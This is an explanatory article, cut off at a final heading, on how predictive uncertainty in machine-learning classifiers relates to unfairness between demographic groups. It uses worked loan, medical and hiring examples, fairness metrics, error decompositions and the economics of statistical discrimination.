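# Predictive uncertainty and unfairness between demographic groups in machine learning

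## What is predictive uncertainty, and how is fairness between groups measured?

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into categories, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and borrowers who will default. Most classifiers first produce a probability, which a person or a rule then turns into a decision. *Predictive uncertainty* is how unsure a classifier is, or should be, about its prediction for one person. It varies from person to person and can differ by race, sex, age or nationality. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such systems treat groups alike. Their usual measures compare decisions and error rates between groups, but not predictive uncertainty.

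### Two applicants with the same score

Suppose a bank has trained five models on its past customers, and two people apply for a loan. For the first applicant, all five models give a 0.6 probability of repayment. For the second, they give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The bank averages the five numbers, so both applicants get a score of 0.6.

A loan officer who sees only the score cannot tell the two cases apart. All five models predict that six in ten people with the first applicant's file will repay, but nothing in the file shows which of them will. If the models are right, this is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which remains however many more examples the bank collects because people with the same recorded features have different outcomes. For the second applicant, at most one of the five numbers can be correct, and more data on similar people would help show which. This is *epistemic uncertainty*,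 which comes from limited data or an unsettled choice of model.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares two everyday questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

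The two parts can be put into numbers. Write p for the probability of repayment that one model gives. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a standard result in probability, the law of total variance, and obtain:

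total uncertainty = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the models

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. For the first applicant, p(1 − p) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every model and the variance across models is zero, so the total is 0.24, all of it aleatoric. For the second applicant, the five values of p(1 − p) are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 and 0, so the aleatoric part is their mean, 0.16. The squared distances of the five probabilities from their average are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, so the epistemic part is their mean, 0.08, and the total is again 0.24.

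The total uncertainty always equals the average probability multiplied by one minus that probability, so two people with the same average probability have the same total. They can differ only in how that total is split, and averaging the probabilities removes this information.

Many researchers use *entropy* instead of variance. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The entropy of the models' average probability is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. Both applicants have a total of 0.97 bits. For the second, about 0.68 is aleatoric and 0.29 epistemic, roughly the same proportions as before. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware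 machine learning, still describes the entropy version as standard practice.

The choice between variance and entropy can be based on how mistakes are penalised. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that variance follows from squared error, and entropy from the logarithmic penalty common in training classifiers. One practical advantage of variance is that it doesn't change if every model's probability rises by the same amount. The models still disagree as much as before, but the entropy-based measure can change.

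### Where the five models come from

An ordinary classifier gives one probability per person, so it can express only aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the bank needs several plausible models. It can train an *ensemble*, a set of models that differ in their random starting points. It can use the *bootstrap*, which trains each model on a new random sample drawn with replacement from the same customers. Or it can build a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its internal settings instead of one fixed value for each, and draw many versions of the network from that distribution. Each method produces a list of probabilities for each applicant, like the second applicant's.

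The methods do not give the same list, though. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that training the members of an ensemble on bootstrap samples makes them more diverse than training them all on the full data, which raises the estimated epistemic uncertainty. The estimate also depends on technical settings such as the learning rate, which developers usually choose for other reasons. The second applicant's 0.08 therefore depends partly on the bank's training choices.

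The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the bank records. Suppose the bank adds job tenure to the file, and people who used to look identical separate into some who repay nine times in ten and others who repay three times in ten. The aleatoric uncertainty, which had looked irreducible, shrinks. But the bank now has fewer past customers who match any one file, so it knows less about each kind of customer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state the general rule that adding features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because learning from more features takes more data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the recorded features, and everything else as epistemic. By that definition, aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible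 only as long as the recorded features stay the same.

Models of the same type can also agree because they share a limitation, which hides uncertainty. Five models that can fit only straight lines may all give the first applicant 0.6 because none of them can represent a bend in the data. For this reason, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) recommends reading epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better knowledge could remove.

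Researchers still disagree about how well the split can be estimated. Bickford Smith and colleagues object that the usual aleatoric figure is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and may be a very bad one. For the second applicant, the formula gives 0.16 by averaging over models, at least four of which are wrong. The irreducible variance is 0.24 if the true chance of repayment is 0.6, and zero if it is 1.0.

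Experiments also cast doubt on how well these estimates separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs, a task where epistemic estimates should do better. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers of about 4 million to 41 million parameters and found that the epistemic share of the entropy fell as the networks grew, to roughly 20% for the largest. This is partly because the entropy formula forces the epistemic part below the aleatoric part when a small ensemble consists of very confident models, regardless of the true epistemic uncertainty.

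Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that epistemic uncertainty should not be defined as the uncertainty that more data can reduce. In Young's example, all the training cases come from one kind of input, whose outcomes are as random as coin flips. A hidden fact determines the outcome for a second kind of input. A single case of the second kind would reveal that fact, but no number of cases of the first kind would. The standard measure still counts the uncertainty about the second kind as entirely epistemic. Similarly, a bank that has lent only to homeowners could find that more data on homeowners doesn't reduce its uncertainty about renters.

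I take these objections to bear more on the labels than on the underlying observation. -->

 

When five models disagree about one person, the answer that person gets depends on which model is used. If the models disagree more about people in one group than in another, the bank has good reason to look for missing data, though the disagreement alone does not prove that data are missing.

### What calibration guarantees

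*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 60% of applicants given a 60% chance of repaying do repay. Analysts check this by grouping people into score bands and comparing each band's average score with the share who repaid. Ensembles and Bayesian networks are not automatically calibrated, as Heiss and colleagues note, and often need a correction after training.

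A model can pass a calibration test without distinguishing between applicants. If a bank gave every applicant its overall repayment rate as a score, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show who was more likely to repay. Calibration also doesn't rule out disagreement between models, as with the second applicant. If 60 out of 100 people like this applicant repay, the score of 60% is calibrated, even though the five models disagree about each of them.

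In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how large that disagreement can be. They estimated the risk of ovarian cancer for the same 100 patients with 59,400 models, varying the training sample, the modelling method, how the tumour was measured and which hospital supplied the data. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points in the worst case. When only the training sample varied, the average span was 4 points. Average performance was about equally good in both cases, so checking it would not have revealed how much the models disagreed about individual patients.

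Calibration over a whole population can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of men and women a 60% chance of repaying a loan, and 50% of the men and 70% of the women repay. The prediction matches the overall repayment rate, but it is too high for the men and too low for the women. *Within-group calibration* rules this out by requiring predictions to match the actual rates in each group separately.

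### Four measures of group fairness

The table below gives invented counts for two groups of 100 applicants. The bank approves everyone with a score of 80% and refuses everyone with a score of 20%.

| Group | Score | Decision | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Approve | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A | 20% | Refuse | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 80% | Approve | 20 | 16 | 4 |
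| B | 20% | Refuse | 80 | 16 | 64 |

Within-group calibration holds exactly. In both groups 80% of those who score 80% would repay, and 20% of those who score 20%.

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates. It fails here because the bank approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. *Equal opportunity* requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. It also fails, because the bank approves 40 of the 50 good borrowers in group A (80%) and 16 of the 32 in group B (50%). *Equalized odds* requires both equal opportunity and equal approval rates among the people who would default. The bank approves 10 of the 50 people who would default in group A (20%) and 4 of the 68 in group B (about 6%).

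A bank cannot always satisfy all four at once. Calibration here requires that, in both groups, four approved applicants repay for each one who defaults. Group B has fewer good borrowers and more bad ones than group A. If the bank approved the same share of good borrowers in each group while keeping that four-to-one ratio, it would have to approve a smaller share of bad borrowers in group B than in group A, which would violate equalized odds. Whenever the groups' true repayment rates differ, calibration and equalized odds cannot both hold unless prediction is perfect.

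Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and each has a weakness. Demographic parity doesn't depend on who would repay. Equal opportunity and equalized odds do, but calculating them requires knowing whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, which the bank normally never learns.

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are also *point-based*, meaning they use only final predictions. Imagine that everyone in group A resembles the first applicant, everyone in group B resembles the second, and 60% of each group would repay. The bank approves anyone whose average score is above 50%, which here is everyone, so all four measures are satisfied. But if the bank had trained only one of its five models, it would have approved everyone in group A whichever model it was, while with two of the five it would have rejected everyone in group B.

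### The 2021 review

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) brought together predictive uncertainty and fairness between groups. Its fifteen authors came from universities, companies and research institutes, including the University of Cambridge, IBM Research, Intel Labs and the non-profit Partnership on AI. They presented it at a conference on AI, ethics and society in May 2021. *Algorithmic Transparency in Machine Learning* (Bhatt, 2022) lists it as the product of a "convening", separately from work on new methods and user studies.

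The paper reviews work from machine learning, fairness, visualisation and human-computer interaction, design, and decision-making, and reports no new experiments. Its main argument is that developers who want to make a system transparent have concentrated on explaining its outputs, and should also measure and communicate how uncertain those outputs are. It discusses using that information to reduce unfairness, improve decisions and help people place the right amount of trust in a system. Much of the rest of the paper covers how to display uncertainty.

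According to the review, uncertainty can appear as unfairness in two ways. Noisy features or outcomes produce aleatoric uncertainty, and skewed sampling produces epistemic uncertainty. For instance, a breast-cancer classifier trained mostly on older patients may make more errors on younger ones.

The sampling part of the claim fits the definitions well, but the noise part fits random errors better than systematic ones. Random errors in a bank's income records mean that people with the same recorded data differ more in their outcomes, which raises the average p(1 − p). Errors that always go in one direction shift p, and five models trained on the same skewed records can all give nearly the same wrong estimate. The review includes an example of systematic error, an algorithm that used medical spending as a proxy for illness and badly underestimated how ill Black patients were.

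## Why are predictions more uncertain for some groups than for others?

A classifier can be less certain about one group because its training data contain few people from that group, because the recorded features describe them less precisely, or because their outcomes vary more. Errors in the recorded outcomes can also make a classifier less certain, but they can make it more certain than it should be.

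### Few examples from a group

*Representation bias* is a mismatch between the people in the training data and the people the classifier will later assess. Suppose 60% of the customers in each of two groups repay their loans, and a bank estimates each group's rate from its own past customers. The standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), where n is the number of past customers in the group. This is 1 percentage point for a group of 2,400 and 10 points for a group of 24. Models trained on different samples will therefore disagree more about the smaller group, and this disagreement is epistemic uncertainty.

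Most classifiers learn from all groups together, so the larger group's data also help with the smaller one. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained a separate classifier for each group, and both groups' error rates rose because each classifier had fewer cases to learn from. Even so, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows mathematically that the same estimation error in a shared model can increase prediction error more for one group than for the other if their features are distributed differently. For instance, a bank that misjudges income from self-employment will make more mistakes about a group with many self-employed people.

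*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a shortage of training data from a group matters less than people often assume. The researchers removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept them in the test data. In eight comparisons covering income, crime, credit, employment and medical images, they measured the equal opportunity gap, here the difference between groups in how often the classifier correctly identifies positive cases. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two comparisons. It grew from 8 to 21 percentage points between men and women in census income data, and from 1 to 6 in chest X-rays. Between married and unmarried people, it shrank from 36 points to 29.

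In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not this round of training included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before classifying it, and they found that a group's share mattered most when the two groups' numbers were clearly different. Their explanation is that when the numbers are similar, what the network learns from one group carries over to the other. Technical differences, such as the angle of the X-ray, usually made the numbers differ more than sex, age or ethnicity did.

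Both studies measured gaps in accuracy or error, not uncertainty. A group's error rate can stay the same while models disagree more about which members will repay. Bhatt and colleagues suggest checking for representation bias by running the model on people who resemble those it will assess in practice. High epistemic uncertainty about these people points to a gap in the training data, though given the 2025 results, filling the gap may not make the model more accurate.

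### Features that describe one group less precisely

In the previous section, applicants who all appeared to have a 60% chance of repaying were split evenly, once job tenure was recorded, into those with a 90% chance and those with a 30% chance. Now suppose tenure records are reliable for group A but mostly missing for group B. The average of p(1 − p) in group A is then (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15. In group B, applicants still all appear to have a 60% chance, so the average is 0.24. The two groups have the same mix of good and bad borrowers, but the aleatoric uncertainty is higher for B.

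Something like this may have happened in the census income data, where Chen and colleagues predicted who earned over $50,000. Among executives and managers, their classifier missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the recorded features may explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers, in which case finer job categories would help.

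Medical measurements can also depend on the laboratory method used. *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication* (Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil, 2025) cites variation of up to 30% between methods for the proteins that indicate Alzheimer's disease. A group whose patients attend many clinics could therefore have noisier records than a group whose patients mostly attend the same one.

### Outcomes that vary more within a group

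Sometimes one group's outcomes are harder to predict. In the version of the income data that Ceccon and colleagues used, 31% of men and 11% of women earned over $50,000, so guessing "low income" is right more often for women. With gender as the only feature, the uncertainty p(1 − p), where p is the probability of earning over $50,000, is 0.21 for men and 0.10 for women.

Features reduce this uncertainty but don't necessarily eliminate the difference between groups. Chen and colleagues estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve with the recorded features. One method gave a range of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, while another gave overlapping ranges. Despite the lower uncertainty for women, the classifier missed about 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, although the margins of error overlap. When high earners are rare in a group, a classifier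 can be confident and usually right about the group but still miss many of its high earners.

### Splitting an error gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues showed how to divide a difference in error between two groups into three parts. *Noise* is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded features. *Bias* is the error that comes from the distance between that best prediction and the average prediction of models trained on different samples. *Variance* is the error that comes from individual models scattering around their average. If p is the true probability of repayment, m the models' average prediction and v the variance of their predictions, the expected squared error for one person is:

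expected error = p(1 − p) + (p − m)² + v

The noise term corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and the variance term to epistemic uncertainty. The bias term has no counterpart in the previous section's uncertainty formula, because calculating it requires more than the models' predictions.

To see how the terms combine, suppose all five of the bank's models give 0.6 to everyone in group A, and 60% of the group repay. For each person in group B, the five models give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and 80% of the group repay.

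| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Group B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B minus A | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.04 |

The overall gap is small only because group B's lower noise offsets most of its higher bias and variance.

More training examples reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new or better features reduce noise. If the bank collected enough data on group B to eliminate the variance, B's error would fall to 0.20, which is lower than A's. If it also eliminated the bias, B's error would be 0.16 and the gap would be 0.08, twice as large as at the start and in the opposite direction. Someone who looked only at the size of the gap would conclude that the bank had made its model less fair, even though nobody's predictions had become worse.

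Chen and colleagues also proved that if noise differs between groups, developers can equalise the groups' expected errors only by adding information or by deliberately making predictions worse than the available features allow. In the example, once the bank has removed bias and variance, it can equalise the errors only by finding features that better predict repayment in group A or by making its predictions for group B worse.

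Variance affects error differently when the bank counts right and wrong decisions instead of squared errors. If most models are wrong about a person, disagreement between them lowers the average error, because some of them are right. So reducing variance can raise a group's error rate.

In the income data, expanding the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers estimated that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false positives. More data seemed more likely to help with a set of book reviews, where the task was to predict the rating from the text. The squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the researchers estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender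 might close the gap completely.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data, but their predictions were not the most accurate. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests where a hospital might look for additional features or patients.

The main practical weakness of this method is that noise and bias are hard to estimate separately when there are many features, although the bank can estimate variance with the bootstrap. Noise is the same for any two models that use the same features, so it cancels when the bank compares them, and the bank can still tell which model has the larger difference in bias between groups.

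The auditing method *FairTree* (2026) looks for subgroups where a model's errors have a different average or a wider spread. In simulations with 500 cases, it usually identified which of the two had changed. The spread, which it calls "variance", can come from noise as well as from disagreement between models, so an auditor who found a wider spread would still not know whether to collect data on more people or better features.

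We also can't predict from the decomposition which term will matter most. Removing a group from the training data should raise the bias or variance of predictions for that group, yet in most of Ceccon and colleagues' comparisons the gap between groups barely changed. A bank would have to test this on its own data.

### Equal noise, unequal error

A model can make larger errors for one group even if the features are equally noisy for everyone and the training data are unlimited. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves this for linear regression, which predicts a number by fitting a straight line.

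To adapt their example to an exam, suppose two thirds of students belong to a group whose average ability is 1, and one third to a group whose average ability is 4. Ability has a variance of 0.5 in the larger group and 1 in the smaller group. The exam adds random error with a variance of 1 to everyone's score. A university wants to estimate ability from the score alone.

A very high score is more likely to contain good luck than bad luck, so the best straight-line prediction moves every score part of the way towards the overall average, which is 2:

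predicted ability = 6/11 + 8/11 × score

Students in the smaller group have an average ability of 4, but the model's average prediction for them is 3.45, an underestimate of 0.55. Students in the larger group have an average ability of 1 and an average prediction of 1.27, an overestimate of 0.27. The average squared error is 0.90 in the smaller group and 0.64 in the larger group, partly because the overall average is further from the smaller group's average than from the larger group's.

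The 0.82 difference between the two average errors is the difference between the groups' average abilities, 3, multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from exam error, 3/11. Testing more students would not change either of the numbers being multiplied. A single margin of error for all students, based on the overall squared error of 0.73, would be too narrow for the smaller group and too wide for the larger one.

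Telling the model which group each student belongs to removes the average under- and overestimates. But two students with the same exam score would receive predictions 1.8 points apart only because they belong to different groups.

Khani and Liang added noise to three real datasets, on crime rates, law students' grades and secondary-school grades. Where the groups had different averages, variances or sizes, noise tended to widen the gap in errors between them. It did not widen the gap between male and female law students, whose data were similar. The proof covers only linear models, so the exact formulas do not apply to the classifiers in most of this section.

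Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same feature repeatedly as a remedy. If each student took two exams and the university averaged the scores, the variance of the exam error would halve, and the difference between the groups' average errors would fall from 0.82 to 0.47.

### Is measurement error reducible?

Researchers disagree about what to call uncertainty that comes from poor measurement. Bhatt and colleagues classify it as aleatoric. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, classify it as reducible and therefore epistemic. It is one of six types in their taxonomy, which follows a machine-learning system from its goals to its use:

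| Type of uncertainty | Question for a lender | Classification by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Desired state | How much of the existing inequality should we correct? | Epistemic |
| Representation | How far do our data differ from the population? | Epistemic |
| Measurement | How well do our features measure what we want to know? | Epistemic |
| Model | How close is our model to the best one? | Epistemic |
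| Prediction | How much could this applicant's outcome vary? | Aleatoric at any one time, but epistemic as data on similar applicants accumulate |
| Feedback | Would the applicants we refused have repaid? | Epistemic in a sense, but nobody can observe the missing outcomes |

Lee and colleagues describe the first four types as global, because they affect the whole system, and the last two as local, because they differ between individuals or subgroups. The taxonomy is broader than the usual two-way split. For example, it includes uncertainty about whether a lender should correct an inequality, which is partly a question of values that no amount of data would settle.

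Their classification of measurement error as epistemic is hard to reconcile with their own definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that tends towards zero as the sample grows. If a bank's income records are unreliable, adding a million customers with equally unreliable records will let it learn very precisely how those records relate to repayment, but it still won't know any applicant's real income.

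But the aleatoric label can also mislead, because uncertainty described as "irreducible" can sometimes be reduced. Bhatt and colleagues themselves say that a hospital could reduce aleatoric uncertainty by switching to a more reliable test. A bank that takes "irreducible" literally may decide that nothing can be done, or settle for a model that accounts for the noise.

The two papers agree about the remedy and differ mainly over whether "reducible" means reducible by more cases or by any new information. Someone choosing what to pay for would find it more useful to ask whether the problem calls for data on more people, better features or better outcome records. Under either definition, a bank with unreliable income records for group B should verify incomes.

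### Labels that are wrong for one group

The *label* is the recorded outcome that a classifier learns to predict. Random errors in labels raise aleatoric uncertainty, just as random errors in income records do. If a bank's repayment records are wrong one time in ten, people with a true 90% chance of repaying will appear to have an 82% chance, and an uncertainty estimate will reflect the resulting rise in p(1 − p) from 0.09 to 0.15.

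Systematic errors in the records can instead make predictions appear more certain for the group they affect. Suppose half the patients with a certain medical file are seriously ill in both group A and group B, but the records identify every ill patient in group A and only two in five in group B. If the features reveal which group a patient belongs to, models trained on enough data will all predict about 50% for group A and 20% for group B. Because the models agree, epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero in both groups. The aleatoric estimate will be 0.25 for group A and 0.16 for group B, so the models will appear more certain about group B, even though only that group's predictions are wrong.

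Ceccon and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data. In the income data, relabelling one in five high-earning women as low earners widened the equal opportunity gap from 8 to 21 percentage points, the same gap they found after removing all women from the training data. Relabelling every high-earning woman widened it to 55 points.

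The effect was largest in datasets where the other features made it easy to work out someone's group, because the classifier could then apply the false pattern to one group alone. When one in five positive labels was wrong, leaving the group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, although most of these differences were within the variation between runs. A bank that responds to high uncertainty by collecting more data with the same faulty labels could therefore make its predictions less fair.

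In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the commercial algorithm from the previous section, which predicted medical spending as a proxy for illness. American health systems were using its scores to select patients with complex needs for extra care. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of barriers to care.

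The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the score substantially understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this difference would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

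Bhatt and colleagues present this case as aleatoric uncertainty in the labels. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure predictive uncertainty. For this system, an aleatoric estimate would have measured how much costs vary, and an epistemic estimate how well the models had learned to predict them, but neither would have compared cost with illness. Chen and colleagues' decomposition of error into noise, bias and variance would also have missed the problem, because it measures error against the recorded label, and they explicitly set aside historical bias in labels.

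The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with separate health records. They then trained new models on the same patients, using different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. An ensemble trained only on cost would not have shown that difference, no matter how many models it contained.

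## How does unequal uncertainty change who is selected?

When a model has little information about the members of a group, it gives most of them predictions close to the group's average. Whether this helps or harms them depends on where the decision-maker sets the cut-off.

### The expected-loss rule

Turning a probability into a decision requires a judgment of how bad each kind of mistake is. The standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest *expected loss*, the average loss weighted by probability. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a breast-cancer model for which a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is p, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of 100p, and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of 1 − p. Reporting cancer has the lower expected loss when 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p exceeds 1/101, about 1%.

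The rule uses only the average probability, so the two loan applicants who both scored 0.6 get the same decision. But uncertainty still affects decisions because it affects each person's average.

In a hypothetical example, 2% of the patients in each of two groups have cancer. Tests divide group A into 80% of patients with a 0.5% chance of cancer and 20% with an 8% chance. The tests are uninformative in group B, so every patient there has a 2% chance. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%, and the model reports cancer for 20% of group A and all of group B. If a missed cancer is only 19 times as bad, the cut-off rises to 1/20, or 5%. The model still reports cancer for 20% of group A but for nobody in group B, so it misses a fifth of the cancers in group A and all of them in group B.

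### Two groups that differ only in noise

The same thing happens when an employer selects applicants with a test. Suppose true quality has the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1. The test score is true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B.

The employer's best estimate of an applicant's quality is the *posterior mean*, the average true quality of people in the same group with the same score. For normal distributions, it is a weighted average of the group mean and the score, and each weight is one divided by the relevant variance. The group mean is 0, so for a score s and an error variance v:

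expected quality = (0 × 1 + s × 1/v) / (1 + 1/v) = s / (1 + v)

An applicant with score s has an expected quality of 0.8s in group A and 0.5s in group B. For a score of 2, the expected quality is 1.6 in group A and 1 in group B.

The scores themselves have a variance of 1 + v. Dividing every score by 1 + v gives estimates with a variance of 1/(1 + v), so their standard deviation is 0.894 in group A and 0.707 in group B. The noisier test produces scores that are more spread out, but estimates that are less spread out. The share of each group above a cut-off follows from the normal distribution:

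| What the employer uses | Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 1 | 13% | 8% |
| Expected quality | −1 | 87% | 92% |
| Raw score | 1 | 19% | 24% |
| Raw score | −1 | 81% | 76% |

With a cut-off of 1 on expected quality, applicants need a score of 1.25 in group A and 2 in group B, whose test is noisier, so a smaller share of group B is selected. With a cut-off of −1, the employer rejects only applicants who are probably weak. The noisier test seldom provides enough evidence of that, so a smaller share of group B is rejected. Ranking by raw score reverses both results, because larger errors push more of group B to both extremes. The two groups are equally good, so the gap comes only from the difference in noise, and its direction depends on the selection rule and the cut-off.

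An employer who is not allowed to consider group membership will rank applicants by raw score, because in this model a higher score means higher expected quality even when the applicant's group is unknown.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that these reversals occur for any amount of noise. If the groups differ only in noise, the reversal occurs when the employer selects exactly half of all applicants. An extended version, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), allows the groups to differ in average quality and the test to be biased. The reversal still occurs, but not necessarily at one half.

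For a fair comparison, the employer should fill the same number of places under each rule. In the next table, the groups are equal in size and there are places for 10.5% of all applicants. Average quality is in standard deviations, and the last two columns show the chance that a very good applicant, with a true quality of 2, is selected.

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true quality | Very good applicant in A | Very good applicant in B |
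|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 8% | 13% | 1.34 | 80% | 66% |
| Equal selection rates | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.39 | 88% | 59% |
| Highest expected quality | 13% | 8% | 1.40 | 93% | 50% |

Emelianov and colleagues proved that equal selection rates improve on raw ranking when the groups differ only in noise. Equal rates can't improve on ranking by expected quality, but in this example an employer who chose them would reduce average quality by only about 1%.

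A very good applicant has a better chance of selection in group A under all three rules, even when the employer selects more people from group B. Under raw ranking, many of group B's extra places go to applicants who scored well by luck. An applicant of average quality has a 6% chance of selection in group B and less than 0.1% in group A.

Equal rates are less certain to help when the employer first draws up a shortlist and then learns each candidate's true quality at interview. Emelianov and colleagues found that equal rates on the shortlist help if it is only slightly longer than the number of places, or very long. At lengths in between, equal rates can slightly lower the quality of the people hired. The model also does not account for how applicants respond to the rule. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) addresses this limitation.

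### Statistical discrimination

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning. In *statistical discrimination*, employers use group membership to interpret imperfect information about individuals. Phelps (1972) presented an early model in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*. Aigner and Cain (1977) restated and criticised it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*.

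Aigner and Cain wrote that Phelps mostly assumed that tests were equally noisy for Black and white workers, and that Black workers had lower average ability. They instead assumed equal average ability and a less reliable test for Black workers. They cited evidence that the SAT, an American college admissions test, predicted Black students' college grades less well.

If an employer hires everyone and pays each worker according to expected productivity, unequal noise in test scores does not lower either group's average pay. White workers with high scores earn more than Black workers with the same scores, but white workers with low scores earn less. Aigner and Cain concluded that this is not economic discrimination between groups, because groups with the same average productivity receive the same average pay.

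A hiring cut-off changes that result. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, a test predicts productivity perfectly for white workers and not at all for Black workers, and the employer hires only people with above-average expected productivity. Half of the white workers and none of the Black workers get jobs. Aigner and Cain thought this version fitted college admissions better than the labour market.

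Risk aversion can also lower a group's pay or chance of selection. A risk-averse employer subtracts a penalty from each estimate in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the test. In the earlier example, the remaining variance in quality is 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If the penalty is half the variance, a cut-off of 1 now selects 11% of group A and 4% of group B. A cut-off of −1 selects 84% of group A and 86% of group B, so group B's advantage at low cut-offs almost disappears. If the penalty equals the variance, a cut-off of −1 also favours group A, selecting 81% of it and 76% of group B.

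Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion could explain the wage gap between Black and white workers with the same schooling, which they put at perhaps 10% to 30%. They argued that large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, that less cautious employers would compete for the underpaid workers, and that a large wage penalty would give someone a reason to develop a better test. They concluded that these theories probably do not explain most labour-market discrimination. Their first two arguments depend on firms competing over wages, so they apply less to a university with a fixed number of places.

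Some economists reject the concept of statistical discrimination. Quartz reported that William Spriggs considered it an example of racism entering economic theory, because it presents bigoted beliefs as the result of observing differences between groups. This objection applies most directly to models that assume one group is less able. The employer example does not assume this, but it does not explain why the test is worse for one group.

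### When a more informative application keeps people out

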